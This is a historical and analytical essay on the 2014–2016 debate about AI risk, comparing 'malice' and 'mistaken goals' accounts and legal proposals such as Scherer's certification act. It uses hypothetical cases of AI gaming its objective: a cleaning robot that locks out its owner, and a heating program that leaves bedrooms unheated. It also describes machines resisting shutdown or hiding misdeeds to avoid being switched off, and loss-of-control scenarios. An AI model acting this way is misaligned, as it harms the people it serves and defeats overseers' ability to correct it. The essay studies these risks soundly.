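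Musk referred to films himself. In June he had told the television channel CNBC that "there's been movies about this". At MIT he said that HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog", as International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* reported. Journalists also added to what he said. According to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI*, he wanted oversight "to prevent the machines from enslaving humanity", but he doesn't mention slavery in the answer that Salon printed.

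Editors gave the critics' articles similar headlines. *Scientific American* called an interview with the AI researcher Oren Etzioni *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. The website Robohub introduced *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (Winfield, 2014) by telling readers that "doomsayers" expected machines like Skynet to overwhelm humanity. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought both sides were arguing about whether machines would turn on people.

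Two films that Rodney Brooks treated as stories about malevolent AI fit the mistaken-goals explanation better. Brooks, a roboticist who had helped to found the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, named *2001*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot* in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He wrote that in all three, a computer decides that people can't be trusted to run things and starts murdering them. But Colossus, a defence computer built to prevent war, seizes power for that purpose, and the computer in *I, Robot* turns on people because it has concluded that doing so will protect humanity.

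In *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*, a column for *Nature*, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies (2016) blamed journalists for a related confusion. He observed that Hawking, Bill Gates and others had never mentioned consciousness in their warnings. In news articles about the threat from AI, he wrote, it was almost always the journalist who brought it up. He gave no count to support this impression, but it fits Musk's and Hawking's remarks. Davies explained the danger with a machine that makes paperclips and another that uses up the earth to calculate pi, neither of which needs malice to do harm. But even he used the language of malice when he recommended building a friendly AI first, "beating any malicious AI to the finish line".

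### Whether a dangerous machine must be malicious

Several critics brought up malice without prompting from journalists. Brooks complained that prominent people outside the field were speculating about "malevolent AI", and described MIRI as having "researchers worrying about evil AI". He clearly misattributed that worry, since Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued since 2001 that a machine would not become hostile by itself.

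The philosopher John Searle, whose argument with Kurzweil in a hotel bar had alarmed Joy, reviewed *Superintelligence* for *The New York Review of Books* in October 2014. He argued that if people fear that a maliciously motivated superintelligence will destroy them, the malicious motive has to be real. Only a conscious being can really have a motive, he said, and computers are not conscious. He concluded that superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" were not a real danger.

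Searle's only argument against the danger that Bostrom described rests on his view of consciousness. If he was right, the argument completely refutes the malice account but does not refute the goal account. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger of AI is in its behaviour, so whether the machine is conscious is irrelevant. Google's engineers had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe without having to settle whether a car has motives.

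Searle came close to granting that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as finding it easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight". An unconscious machine can therefore kill if a person gives it that objective. Under the mistaken-goals account, a person still gives the machine a harmful objective, but by mistake. Searle also distinguished a computer model of a heart from an artificial heart, which pumps blood. That distinction weakens his case, because a program that controls a dam can cause a real flood.

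Searle had less excuse than Brooks, because he had read Bostrom's book. Bostrom wrote in it that his definition of superintelligence left open whether such a system would be conscious, and that he made no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality". MIRI later pointed out that Searle mentioned neither passage.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, agreed with Bostrom more than he seems to have realized. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) complained that people who imagine AI disasters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal itself comes from somewhere else. He attributed the urges of despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate. He thought it telling that people who predicted disaster did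 not consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals in the same way. Pinker concluded from this separation that a clever machine need not want power, while Bostrom concluded that it might want nothing except paperclips and that power would help it make them. Pinker asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards and treated the question as nearly unanswerable. The cleaning robot described at the beginning illustrates one possible reason, since it locked the door on its owner because that plan scored twenty-five more points.

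Pinker did not name the people he accused. His charge fits Warwick, who had imagined robots hunting people for sport, but not Russell, who had explained his concern on the same website two months earlier without attributing any psychology to the machine he described.

In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) made the biological argument more carefully. He wrote that self-interest belongs to things that reproduce, and that "computers don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off". McGinnis had made much the same argument in 2010, and Law & Liberty's *Should We Fear Our Machine Overlords?* repeats McGinnis's version almost word for word. Pagel allowed that people might become dangerously dependent on machines, and that machines that had to compete for electricity or petrol to survive might become self-interested. He did not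 consider a machine that has no interest in surviving but cannot finish its task if someone switches it off.

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, argued that the public confused intelligence with autonomy. In *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he likened fearing that an AI will start doing what it wants to fearing that a calculator will start making its own calculations. He gave the example of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but had no desire to try another. He added that viruses and cyber-weapons do act on their own, some of them scary, but are not intelligent.

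This partly holds as an argument against the goal account. If a person reads every answer that a machine gives and decides what to do next, a badly chosen objective can do only as much harm as that person allows. But that protection comes from the person's control over what happens next, not from the nature of intelligence. MIRI predicted that developers would have economic reasons to make systems more general and autonomous, and developers have since built many that carry out long tasks alone. Etzioni's comparison also leaves out where the goal comes from. Russell assumed only that a machine would pursue the purposes people gave it, not that it would invent its own.

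### Centuries away

Most of the critics also argued that there was plenty of time. This is one of the few arguments that apply equally to hostile machines and to machines with mistaken goals.

Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". To succeed, he argued, such an AI would need to be able to understand the world directly, handle tools better than people do, and understand people well enough to outwit them. He wrote that each of these was much harder than making an aircraft land on a branch like a bird, which engineers had only recently managed after a century of flight. He predicted that, with great luck, machines would have the intentions of a lizard in thirty years.

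A machine with a mistaken goal would also need most of these abilities before it could threaten humanity, so Brooks's example of the Roomba is partly reassuring. The Roomba does not know that people exist and treats a person in its way like any other obstacle. Brooks took this to mean that it could not be evil. But the Roomba is safe because it is small and can do very little, and a much stronger machine that could not tell a person from a chair would be more dangerous because of that ignorance.

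Brooks's dates were less convincing than his list of abilities. He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that experts did no better than anyone else. Many of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, but wrote in the same post that it would most likely take centuries. Sotala commented that this was an odd conclusion to draw from his paper, since not knowing the date is no reason to think it is distant.

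Searle wrote that Bostrom expected intelligent computers "soon", but Bostrom thought the experts he surveyed had given too little probability to later dates. Their median answers gave a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by about 2070. MIRI gave a reason to start work on safety early even if such machines were far off. If building a very capable AI takes 200 years and learning to build a safe one takes 250, people will live with unsafe AI for 50 years.

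Etzioni went further than Brooks, writing in 2014 that "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid annihilating humanity. If an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs comes once every 66 million years, the chance of one in any 25-year period is about one in 2.6 million. Etzioni would have needed extraordinary evidence to put full AI below that. The evidence he gave, in an extract that the University of Washington (2014) published as *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, was that programs could not yet read elementary school textbooks or pass fourth-grade science tests, both of which they now do easily.

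Two years later Etzioni surveyed AI researchers about when superintelligence would arrive and reported the results in *MIT Technology Review*. He treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few of the researchers saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that 67.5 per cent had chosen "more than 25 years" and that 75 per cent thought superintelligence would come eventually. By subtraction, 7.5 per cent expected it within 25 years, which fits poorly with Etzioni's earlier view that an asteroid was more likely. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey.

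Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would come. Bostrom had asked about danger, and more than half of the leading researchers who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. Bostrom's survey is better evidence of how dangerous researchers thought AI would be, although "bad" includes outcomes far short of extinction.

By then, Etzioni and his critics hardly disagreed about malice. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness", but they blamed the media, not Etzioni, for the idea that it does. In a response printed below their article, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

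### Table saws, drones and the cost of caution

Pinker made a better argument than the one about alpha males when he directly addressed mistaken goals. He described the worry that an AI would be so good at one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it would "run roughshod" over others, such as human safety. He replied that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. He said progress was slow and people would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". The common sense that makes table saws and space heaters safe would be enough, he argued, without a new moral philosophy.

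Whether Pinker is right depends on what engineers can learn from earlier machines. A table saw without a guard injures its first careless user, so its makers discover the fault quickly and with little harm, and the saw does not change afterwards. The bottling program would pass every test in a wet year and show its fault only in a drought, or after an upgrade gave it control of the reservoir. Gradual progress would still help, because its owners would learn something from each small drought. Pinker's argument therefore holds against the goal account as long as progress stays slow and early failures resemble later ones, but progress has not stayed slow.

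His argument about human malice was weaker. He wrote that an evil genius who wanted to destroy humanity with robots would have to recruit a team with perfect secrecy, loyalty and competence, and escape detection, betrayal and bad luck. If there are five such conditions and each independently has a one in ten chance of being met, the plot has a one in 100,000 chance of success. This reasoning is sound for a conspiracy, but a decent company with loyal employees can write a bad objective without any secrecy or evil genius.

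In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) asked readers to imagine cheap, printable drones that fly around killing people. The victims would be just as dead whether terrorists, disaffected teenagers or an AI launched the drones, so his argument did not depend on what an AI's goals were. He wanted society to control the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world, and thought that worrying about the algorithm was "a massive misdirection". Lanier's piece started the conversation that includes Russell's essay.

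Lanier's proposal works against malicious people, malicious machines and machines with mistaken goals, as long as people can do without the dangerous device. Governments can forbid assassination drones, but they can't forbid dams, power stations or bottling plants, any of which a program with the wrong objective could use to do harm. Lanier also summarised Hawking and Musk as saying that the machines "must be stopped". He misreported the remedy, though not the motive, since Hawking had asked for research and Musk for oversight.

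Some critics of the warnings also objected that holding AI back would mean losing its benefits. In *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, treated extermination by AI as one of several myths, alongside others about jobs and privacy. He urged policymakers to support AI and not slow it down. Etzioni likewise wrote that gloomy predictions overlook the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Dafoe and Russell replied that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity.

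Regulation can do this kind of harm whatever the explanation of the danger. Suppose that a rule delays by two years a technology that would save 30,000 lives a year, causing 60,000 deaths that the technology would have prevented. If the rule also lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, it saves about 740,000 expected lives among the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016. A reduction of only one in a million would save 7,400, making it a bad rule. The think tank's case against regulation holds only if the risk is very small or the rule is ineffective, and showing that machines will not be malicious establishes neither.

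| Critic | Argument against malice | Argument that also applies to mistaken goals | Where that argument is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Machines lack the intentions that evil requires | Machines lack the abilities to do great harm | It lasts only until they gain them |
| Searle | Nothing unconscious has a real motive | None | |
| Etzioni | Intelligent machines do not form their own purposes | People direct the tools, and superintelligence is far off | People may let the tools act alone |
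| Pinker | The urge to dominate comes from primate evolution | Engineers will add safeguards step by step | Early tests may not reveal later faults |
| Pagel | Machines did not evolve self-interest | None | |
| Lanier | None | Control the devices that do physical harm | Many useful devices can do harm |

### Attempts to correct the record

In its reply to Brooks and Searle, MIRI distinguished three mistakes their readers might make: that people who worry about advanced AI are worried about present AI, that they think advanced AI is near, and that they expect it to be malevolent. To show that harm does not require malice, MIRI described the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty algorithms lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012. The example is a good one against Searle because the losses did not depend on whether the software was conscious. It is a weaker example of a mistaken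 goal because the defective code makes the case closer to a malfunction.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Tegmark, tried to reach a wider public. In January 2015 it published an open letter, drafted by Russell, that thousands of people signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015) quotes the letter's central sentence: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." That sentence does not use Musk's image of a demon, and a researcher who thought his remarks absurd could sign it without embarrassment.

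The institute also published a page about common myths. It listed AI turning evil or conscious as mythical worries, and gave the actual worry as competent AI with goals different from ours. In June 2015 it promoted a lecture in which Russell corrected public misconceptions about the risk. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes his summary, which begins with the "dire warnings" in the news from Musk, Gates and Russell's own co-author, Hawking.

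Etzioni's concession about the media suggests that the correction had some effect on specialists, but in 2020 Russell and Pinker were still debating whether AI threatened human existence, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Air Mail's *The View from Here* suggests that Hollywood might be one reason few people listened to Russell.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft examined three decades of discussion of AI in *The New York Times*. They measured how much the newspaper discussed AI, how optimistic or pessimistic the discussion was, and how often particular hopes and concerns came up. These measurements are better evidence of how newspapers usually described the danger than quotations from a few famous people.

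Discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and had consistently been more optimistic than pessimistic. Worry about losing control of AI had grown in recent years, along with ethical concerns and worry about jobs, while hopes for healthcare and education had also risen. Growing worry about control is compatible with mostly optimistic discussion. For example, if the share of articles that raise loss of control tripled from 5 to 15 per cent, 85 per cent would still not mention it.

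The study is good evidence that at least one serious newspaper did more than spread alarm. It cannot show how many people feared malice, because loss of control could result from either malice or a mistaken goal. An article about Russell's genie would add to the same total as one reporting that machines would enslave humanity. Separating the two would require sorting the articles by the reason given, as hostility, a mistaken goal, some other cause or none, and recording whether that reason came from the person giving the warning, the journalist or a critic. *The New York Times* is also unlikely to be typical of the websites that reported Musk's demon.

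Later studies of the news disagree about its tone. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarises two of them. Sanguinetti and Palomo found that news outlets often present AI as something to fear, an autonomous and opaque entity beyond human control. Puzanova and colleagues found that coverage often emphasises benefits and plays down risks, and that it encourages people to attribute human qualities to the technology. Readers who think of a machine as a person may expect it to hold grudges, so even favourable coverage could lead them to fear malice from AI.

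## Robot law and Matthew Scherer's certification proposal, 2010–2016

Lawyers had a professional reason to treat machines as people. To convict someone of a serious crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove what the accused intended or knew, so when a robot causes a death, a lawyer may ask what the robot intended. That question can turn into a discussion of whether the machine is malicious, because common-law courts define murder as killing with "malice aforethought". The legal term doesn't require ill will, so a contract killer who has nothing against the victim still meets the definition.

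### Whether a robot can commit a crime

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, the law professor Hallevy (2010) proposed three models of criminal liability. Under the first, a person commits the crime through the machine, for example when a programmer makes a factory robot crush a colleague. Under the second, the person did not plan the crime but is guilty because it was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. Under the third, the machine itself is the offender.

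The first two models require a court to examine only a human's mental state, but they do not cover every case. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, in Bar News, explains that the first model works well when a programmer uses a robot as a tool, but badly when a system commits an offence because of its own accumulated experience. Anyone who still wants to find a culprit then has to consider the machine itself.

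Suppose the cleaning robot locks its owner out on a freezing night and the owner dies. If "intend" means choosing an action for its effect, the robot intended to keep the owner out, because its program predicted that a locked door would raise the score. Everyday speech does not distinguish this meaning, which fits the goal account, from wanting something as a person does, which encourages the malice account. The prosecutor has no evidence that the robot wanted anything in that second sense.

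Hallevy also wrote, in *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, that in most cases people fear AI robots because they do not think robots are subject to the law, especially criminal law. Joy, Hawking and Russell had not given this reason, and criminal law would not have reassured them. A penalty deters a robot only if it lowers the robot's score, and the threat of being switched off would give the robot a reason to hide what it had done.

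*The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto* defends the usual legal view that robots cannot be criminals because they are not conscious. Searle used much the same premise to argue that superintelligent machines are not a real danger. A robot's lack of consciousness is a good reason to acquit it, but does not make it any safer.

### HAL and the missing principal

Most robot law concerned compensation, not punishment. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, asked who should pay when a machine injures someone and nobody can trace the injury to a human mistake. He began with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In law, an agent acts for someone else, called the principal, who often has to pay for harm the agent does. An employee who abandons the job for their own purposes stops acting as an agent. Vladeck thought HAL had done this by turning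 on the crew, and so was no longer anyone's agent.

He called HAL "he" because the film portrays the computer as a living being, and he reasoned about HAL much as he would about a disobedient employee. Sentient beings often choose to break rules, he wrote, and experts had long worried that a machine able to think could do the same. He cited Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* and Joy. He wrote of "emerging evidence" that intelligent machines can learn to break rules to preserve themselves, but his sources were Bostrom's theoretical paper and two news stories.

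Bostrom's argument does not require a machine to disobey, since it may protect itself in order to finish its task. HAL may be such a machine, because in Vladeck's own summary of the film, HAL tells the surviving astronaut that the plan to deactivate him jeopardises the mission. Vladeck nevertheless concluded that HAL had come to value self-preservation above human life. In a more careful footnote, he wrote that his legal problem can arise without a machine choosing to break a rule, as long as its programming does not settle what it will do in every situation.

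In his main example, nobody intends harm. A pedestrian, Mrs. Arnold, darts in front of a driverless car that its designers programmed to avoid hitting people at all costs. The car could brake as hard as possible or swerve into a brick wall, a crash its passengers would probably survive. Instead it brakes gently and injures her. She would struggle to win an ordinary product liability case because the car's mechanical parts worked, jurors might think its choice sensible, and proving that a better design existed would require expensive experts.

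Vladeck wanted strict liability for these inexplicable accidents. He argued that an innocent victim should not bear the loss, that the makers could spread it through their prices, that everyone would spend less on lawyers, and that predictable rules would encourage innovation. If a million cars cause ten such accidents a year, at $2 million each, an extra $20 a year per car covers the cost. He would divide that cost among all the firms that helped to build the car, or make the car a legal person with its own insurance.

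This proposal suits a machine that departs from its instructions. If the instructions were wrong, as with the cleaning robot, they explain the accident, and the victim must again argue that the design was defective.

### Emergence, and the temptation to see a person

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, promised readers of *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that they would find no references to HAL. He also avoided the word "autonomy", because it suggests that a robot decides to act, and he saw little to gain from pretending that the robots of his day had "anything like intent". He preferred "emergence", meaning useful behaviour that arises from simple rules without anyone planning it in detail. Ants do complicated things in this way.

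Calo thought emergence would trouble the law because lawyers assign fault with "deeply human concepts", such as a guilty mind in criminal law and foreseeability in accident cases. When designers build a machine to surprise them, it may harm someone in a way that no one intended or foresaw. Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law* reports his example of a hybrid car that is designed to prioritise efficiency and learns to start each day with a full battery. One night the owners forget to plug it in, so it runs its petrol engine to recharge. If the car is in a closed garage, the exhaust could kill the family. "Something goes wrong, but there's no perpetrator," Calo said.

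Calo's example of the car in the garage fits the mistaken-goals explanation of AI danger. The car does what its designers asked for, but they failed to account for the air in the house, and nobody involved is hostile. Calo reached this explanation through accident law, without any theory of superintelligence.

Calo also expected people to keep treating robots as people, even if lawyers told them not to. He repeated an account of a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. In a Stanford experiment, people who worked through a robot assigned it more of the blame for failure if it looked more human. Calo thought the law might eventually need a category halfway between a person and an object.

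In 2013 Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, warned against the "Android Fallacy", their name for the mistake of supposing that a robot which looks or behaves like a person is one for legal purposes. They regarded robots as tools and expected legislators who forgot this to write bad rules. A cleaning robot that tips out its bin would still do so for the same reason if someone gave it a face and a pleasant voice.

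Their warning is a good defence against the malice account, but "tool" can mislead too. People expect a tool to do what its user wants, but the hybrid car is a tool that kills its users by pursuing a priority its designers chose. Jack Balkin of Yale avoided both words in his reply to Calo, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). The first problem he identified was how to divide rights and responsibilities among human beings when machines behave unpredictably, which a court can settle without deciding what the machine is.

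Very little of this work concerned existential risk. Vladeck mentioned the debate over whether to build intelligent machines at all, then returned to traffic accidents. Calo described himself as conservative about the technology and expected legal trouble "long before the advent of science fiction". Both wrote about harms for which a victim could sue someone in court.

### Scherer on losing control

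Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, became interested in AI because of public warnings from Musk, Gates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (Conn, 2016). In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) quoted Musk's call for oversight and asked which part of government could best provide it. In a footnote, he quoted Wozniak's prediction that machines would "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently", which attributes the danger to efficiency rather than hatred.

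Scherer was careful with words that suggest a mind. He explained in footnotes that "autonomous", "learning" and "experience" did not imply consciousness. He also declined to define AI as a machine that pursues goals, because people use "goal" to mean "intention", and whether a machine can have intentions seemed to him a metaphysical question. He added that if a goal were any purpose someone could state, a simple stamping machine would have one. He instead defined AI as a machine that performs tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them, and admitted that this definition was circular.

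Scherer's first worry was foreseeability. C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer, found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells did, which surprised pathologists. Programs find such answers because they can search more possibilities than people can and do not share human assumptions. A system that keeps learning after its sale is even harder to predict. A court might treat what it learned as a new cause of an accident, for which the designer is not responsible, and the victim would get nothing. Scherer pointed out that the designers wanted the system to act in ways they did not expect, even if they did not want the particular act that caused the harm.

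Scherer's second worry was that people might lose control of an AI system through a malfunction, a security breach, the speed of computers or flawed programming. He distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when nobody can. He wrote that even a loss of general control need not be very dangerous if the system's objectives match the public's. He expected this to be hard to arrange because human values are nearly impossible to define precisely.

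Scherer illustrated the problem with an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI. Designers tell a system to minimise human suffering. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the system's best plan is to kill everyone. He wrote that the risk here comes from the machine's "fundamental indifference" to what its designers meant, not from "malevolence" or a failure to understand them.

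This is the goal account, stated as clearly as in any legal text of the period. Scherer took it from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's essay for Edge and a research agenda from MIRI, all cited in his footnotes. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, for comments on a draft. Another footnote quotes Posner's remark that military robots might "turn on their creators". Posner's sentence begins "Unless carefully programmed", so he too attributes the danger to programming. Reviewers who quoted his lines about zoos and slavery did not convey this.

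Scherer attributed the catastrophic version to "a growing chorus" of academics and entrepreneurs, without endorsing it himself. He wrote that people did not have to accept it to see that control would become a problem. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs had moved the stock market violently before people could react. Stock trades can at least in theory be reversed, but if the catastrophic version proved more than theoretical, he wrote, the law would have to act before the harm occurred.

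### Research that regulators cannot see

Acting early requires finding the developers, and Scherer described four obstacles. AI research can be discreet, because it needs little visible equipment, and diffuse, with contributors scattered across the world. It can also be discrete, because people design the parts separately, without knowing how others will combine them. The finished system may be opaque, so outsiders cannot find its faults.

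Scherer used the example of scikit-learn, free machine-learning software that anyone could propose changes to. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. None of them could know what products would later contain their work. By comparison, a car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together.

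McGinnis had used similar facts to argue that a ban on AI was unenforceable. Scherer thought McGinnis had, if anything, overstated the resources a researcher needed, but he was more hopeful about regulation. He reasoned that people can develop AI in a garage, but the most advanced AI will not necessarily come from one. Governments, large companies and research institutions owned most of the fastest computers, and regulators can find a company as large as Google, which had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in 2014.

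Scherer answered the other obstacles by noting that courts had long divided blame among the makers of a car's parts, and that legislators could require companies to publish their code or reward them for doing so. He thought an AI treaty like the one Wilson proposed was unlikely unless national rules came first or a strong consensus formed that AI threatened a global catastrophe. Countries had already failed to agree on trade at Doha and on climate at Copenhagen.

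Scherer also considered McGinnis's proposed grants for safety research. He found them useful but insufficient, because private companies would far outspend the government and publishing a safe method does not make anyone use it. He wanted a law that gave developers a reason to use safe methods.

### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer's proposed law would divide the work among three institutions. Legislators have democratic authority but little expertise, so they would set the law's purpose, which is to ensure that AI is safe, secure, open to human control and "aligned with human interests". A new agency of specialists would write the detailed rules and examine individual systems. Courts would handle lawsuits, because they are good at establishing what happened in one case but bad at judging a whole technology.

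A company that wanted a certificate would test its system under the agency's rules. It would then hand over the complete source code, a description of every test environment, and the results. The agency would run its own tests and compare the system with published standards, which might cover the risk of physical injury, the means of human control and "goal alignment". It could limit a certificate to certain settings, for example, to roads but not airspace.

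Certification would be voluntary, and the agency could not ban anything. Companies would have an incentive to certify their systems because certification would reduce their liability. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If the system was uncertified, every company that developed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that company would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

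The standard of goal alignment would lead an examiner to look at the cleaning robot's scoring rule, while the detailed rules of Wilson's treaty would not. Scherer did not explain how to test for alignment and left the standards to the agency.

### A fault that the tests missed

Suppose a certified program runs the heating in a block of flats. Its objective is to spend as little as possible on fuel while keeping the sensor in every living room at 18 degrees. During its first winter, it learns to save fuel by shutting off the bedroom radiators, because the bedrooms have no sensors. The agency had tested it for three weeks in mild weather, when the bedrooms stayed warm anyway. In January, an elderly tenant's bedroom falls to five degrees. She needs long hospital treatment, and her losses come to $400,000.

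Who pays depends on what the companies did.

| Situation | What the tenant must prove | Who bears the $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, and the developer took reasonable care | Negligence, which she cannot prove | The tenant |
| Certified, but the developer ignored an earlier complaint about cold bedrooms | Negligence | The developer |
| As above, but all the companies involved are insolvent and she recovers only $100,000 | Negligence | The agency's compensation fund pays the other $300,000 |
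| Certified, but the installer altered the program and the alteration caused the harm | That the altered program harmed her | The installer |
| Never certified | That the program harmed her | Any company in the chain, which can then sue the others |

In the first row's case, a victim who cannot prove negligence gets nothing from the fund, because Scherer designed it for victims who win a negligence case and then find that nobody has the money to pay. Yet someone worried about mistaken goals would expect harm to come from a badly chosen objective that careful people overlooked and that passed the agency's tests. Vladeck would have made the companies pay when nobody could fairly blame the harm on a defect. Under Scherer's Act, Mrs. Arnold would probably lose if the car had a certificate.

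Scherer reasoned that few companies would hand over their source code for a certificate that did not reduce their liability, so the agency would examine fewer systems before release. Reducing liability is fair if the examiners catch enough faults to make up for the victims who go unpaid. The Act could keep the incentive and still pay the tenant if the fund also covered harm caused without negligence. Gless, Silverman and Weigend, writing about criminal law and robots, listed a fund for people harmed by robots among the options for private law.

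### Harm that no defendant could pay for

Liability gives a developer too little reason to be careful when the possible harm far exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion builds a far more capable system whose objective also leaves something out, and the system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. If a court valued each of the 7.4 billion lives of 2016 at $10 million, the expected harm would be $740 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100,000. If a safeguard costs $5 million, the company saves money by leaving it out.

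Even the $100,000 is too high, because a court would have to survive to award it. Strict liability would not help, since the difficulty is collecting the money, not proving fault. Joint and several liability would not help either, because the additional defendants would also be dead. The agency would have to keep enough in its fund to cover the claims it expected, but no fund could cover claims on this scale. Vladeck's carmakers could add a small sum to the price of each car because most of their customers would still be alive to pay it.

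Scherer acknowledged in his introduction that rules applied after the fact might be ineffective, particularly if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk. He attributed the danger to the machine's indifference, but he built his Act mainly around lawsuits because he wanted to avoid "the innovation-stifling effects" of an agency that could ban systems.

### Danaher's doubts

Scherer had posted a draft in May 2015, and the legal philosopher John Danaher discussed it in two posts on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Danaher was untroubled by some of the problems Scherer raised. He would define AI broadly and let regulators decide what deserved their attention, since laws already regulate energy, medicine and transport without precise definitions. He thought either strict liability or vicarious liability, under which one party is liable for what another does, could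 fill the gap left by AI's unforeseeable behaviour.

He had more serious doubts about the Act. Scherer had described scattered developers whom regulators could hardly find. But his incentives would work best on companies with a product to sell, and a loose network of volunteers may not want to sell anything. Scherer replied, in effect, that the important systems would come from large companies.

Danaher's other objection, in the second IEET post, was that an agency's staff will not be well placed to certify AI systems as safe if the systems act in ways their own designers cannot anticipate. Scherer conceded part of this, writing that experts on current AI might struggle to judge later kinds and that some dangers might appear only in public use. However, an examiner does not have to predict everything a system will do if the certificate limits what the system can affect. The agency could have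 certified the heating program on condition that nobody let it turn a bedroom radiator off completely. But the examiner would have to think of bedrooms first, and such conditions get harder to write as a system gains more ways to act.

Danaher thought the scheme was probably better than nothing, but doubted that anyone convinced of an existential threat would see much value in it. Scherer did not really disagree. He offered his proposal as a starting point for discussion and listed alternatives, including compulsory insurance and FDA-style approval before sale. He wrote that the more rigorous approach of requiring approval might be necessary if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk.

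Approval before sale would have given the agency power to refuse the heating program, but it would come too late for a system that does its damage while the developer is still testing it. The Act's testing rules best address this danger, though Scherer introduced them mainly so that companies could gather data without facing strict liability. The rules might forbid tests on networked computers, on machines that can handle physical objects, or on systems above a certain level of computing power. A developer that ignored them would lose its exemption from strict liability, but nobody could collect damages if the test caused human extinction.

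## Government reports on AI in 2016

Scherer wanted legislators to create an agency for AI. In 2016, the year his article appeared, officials in Washington and politicians in London and Brussels published views on what governments should do. All of them mentioned machines that might surpass human intelligence, but none predicted that the machines would be malicious or explained why they would do harm.

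### The White House and the same policy either way

In 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for comments. Its report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in October. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, gave its view of superintelligence in a few paragraphs, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprinted.

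The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that "General AI" was at least decades away. It used the term for a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. It then described how such a system might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far ahead of people. In a "dystopian vision" of this process, people could not understand or control the machines, and would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

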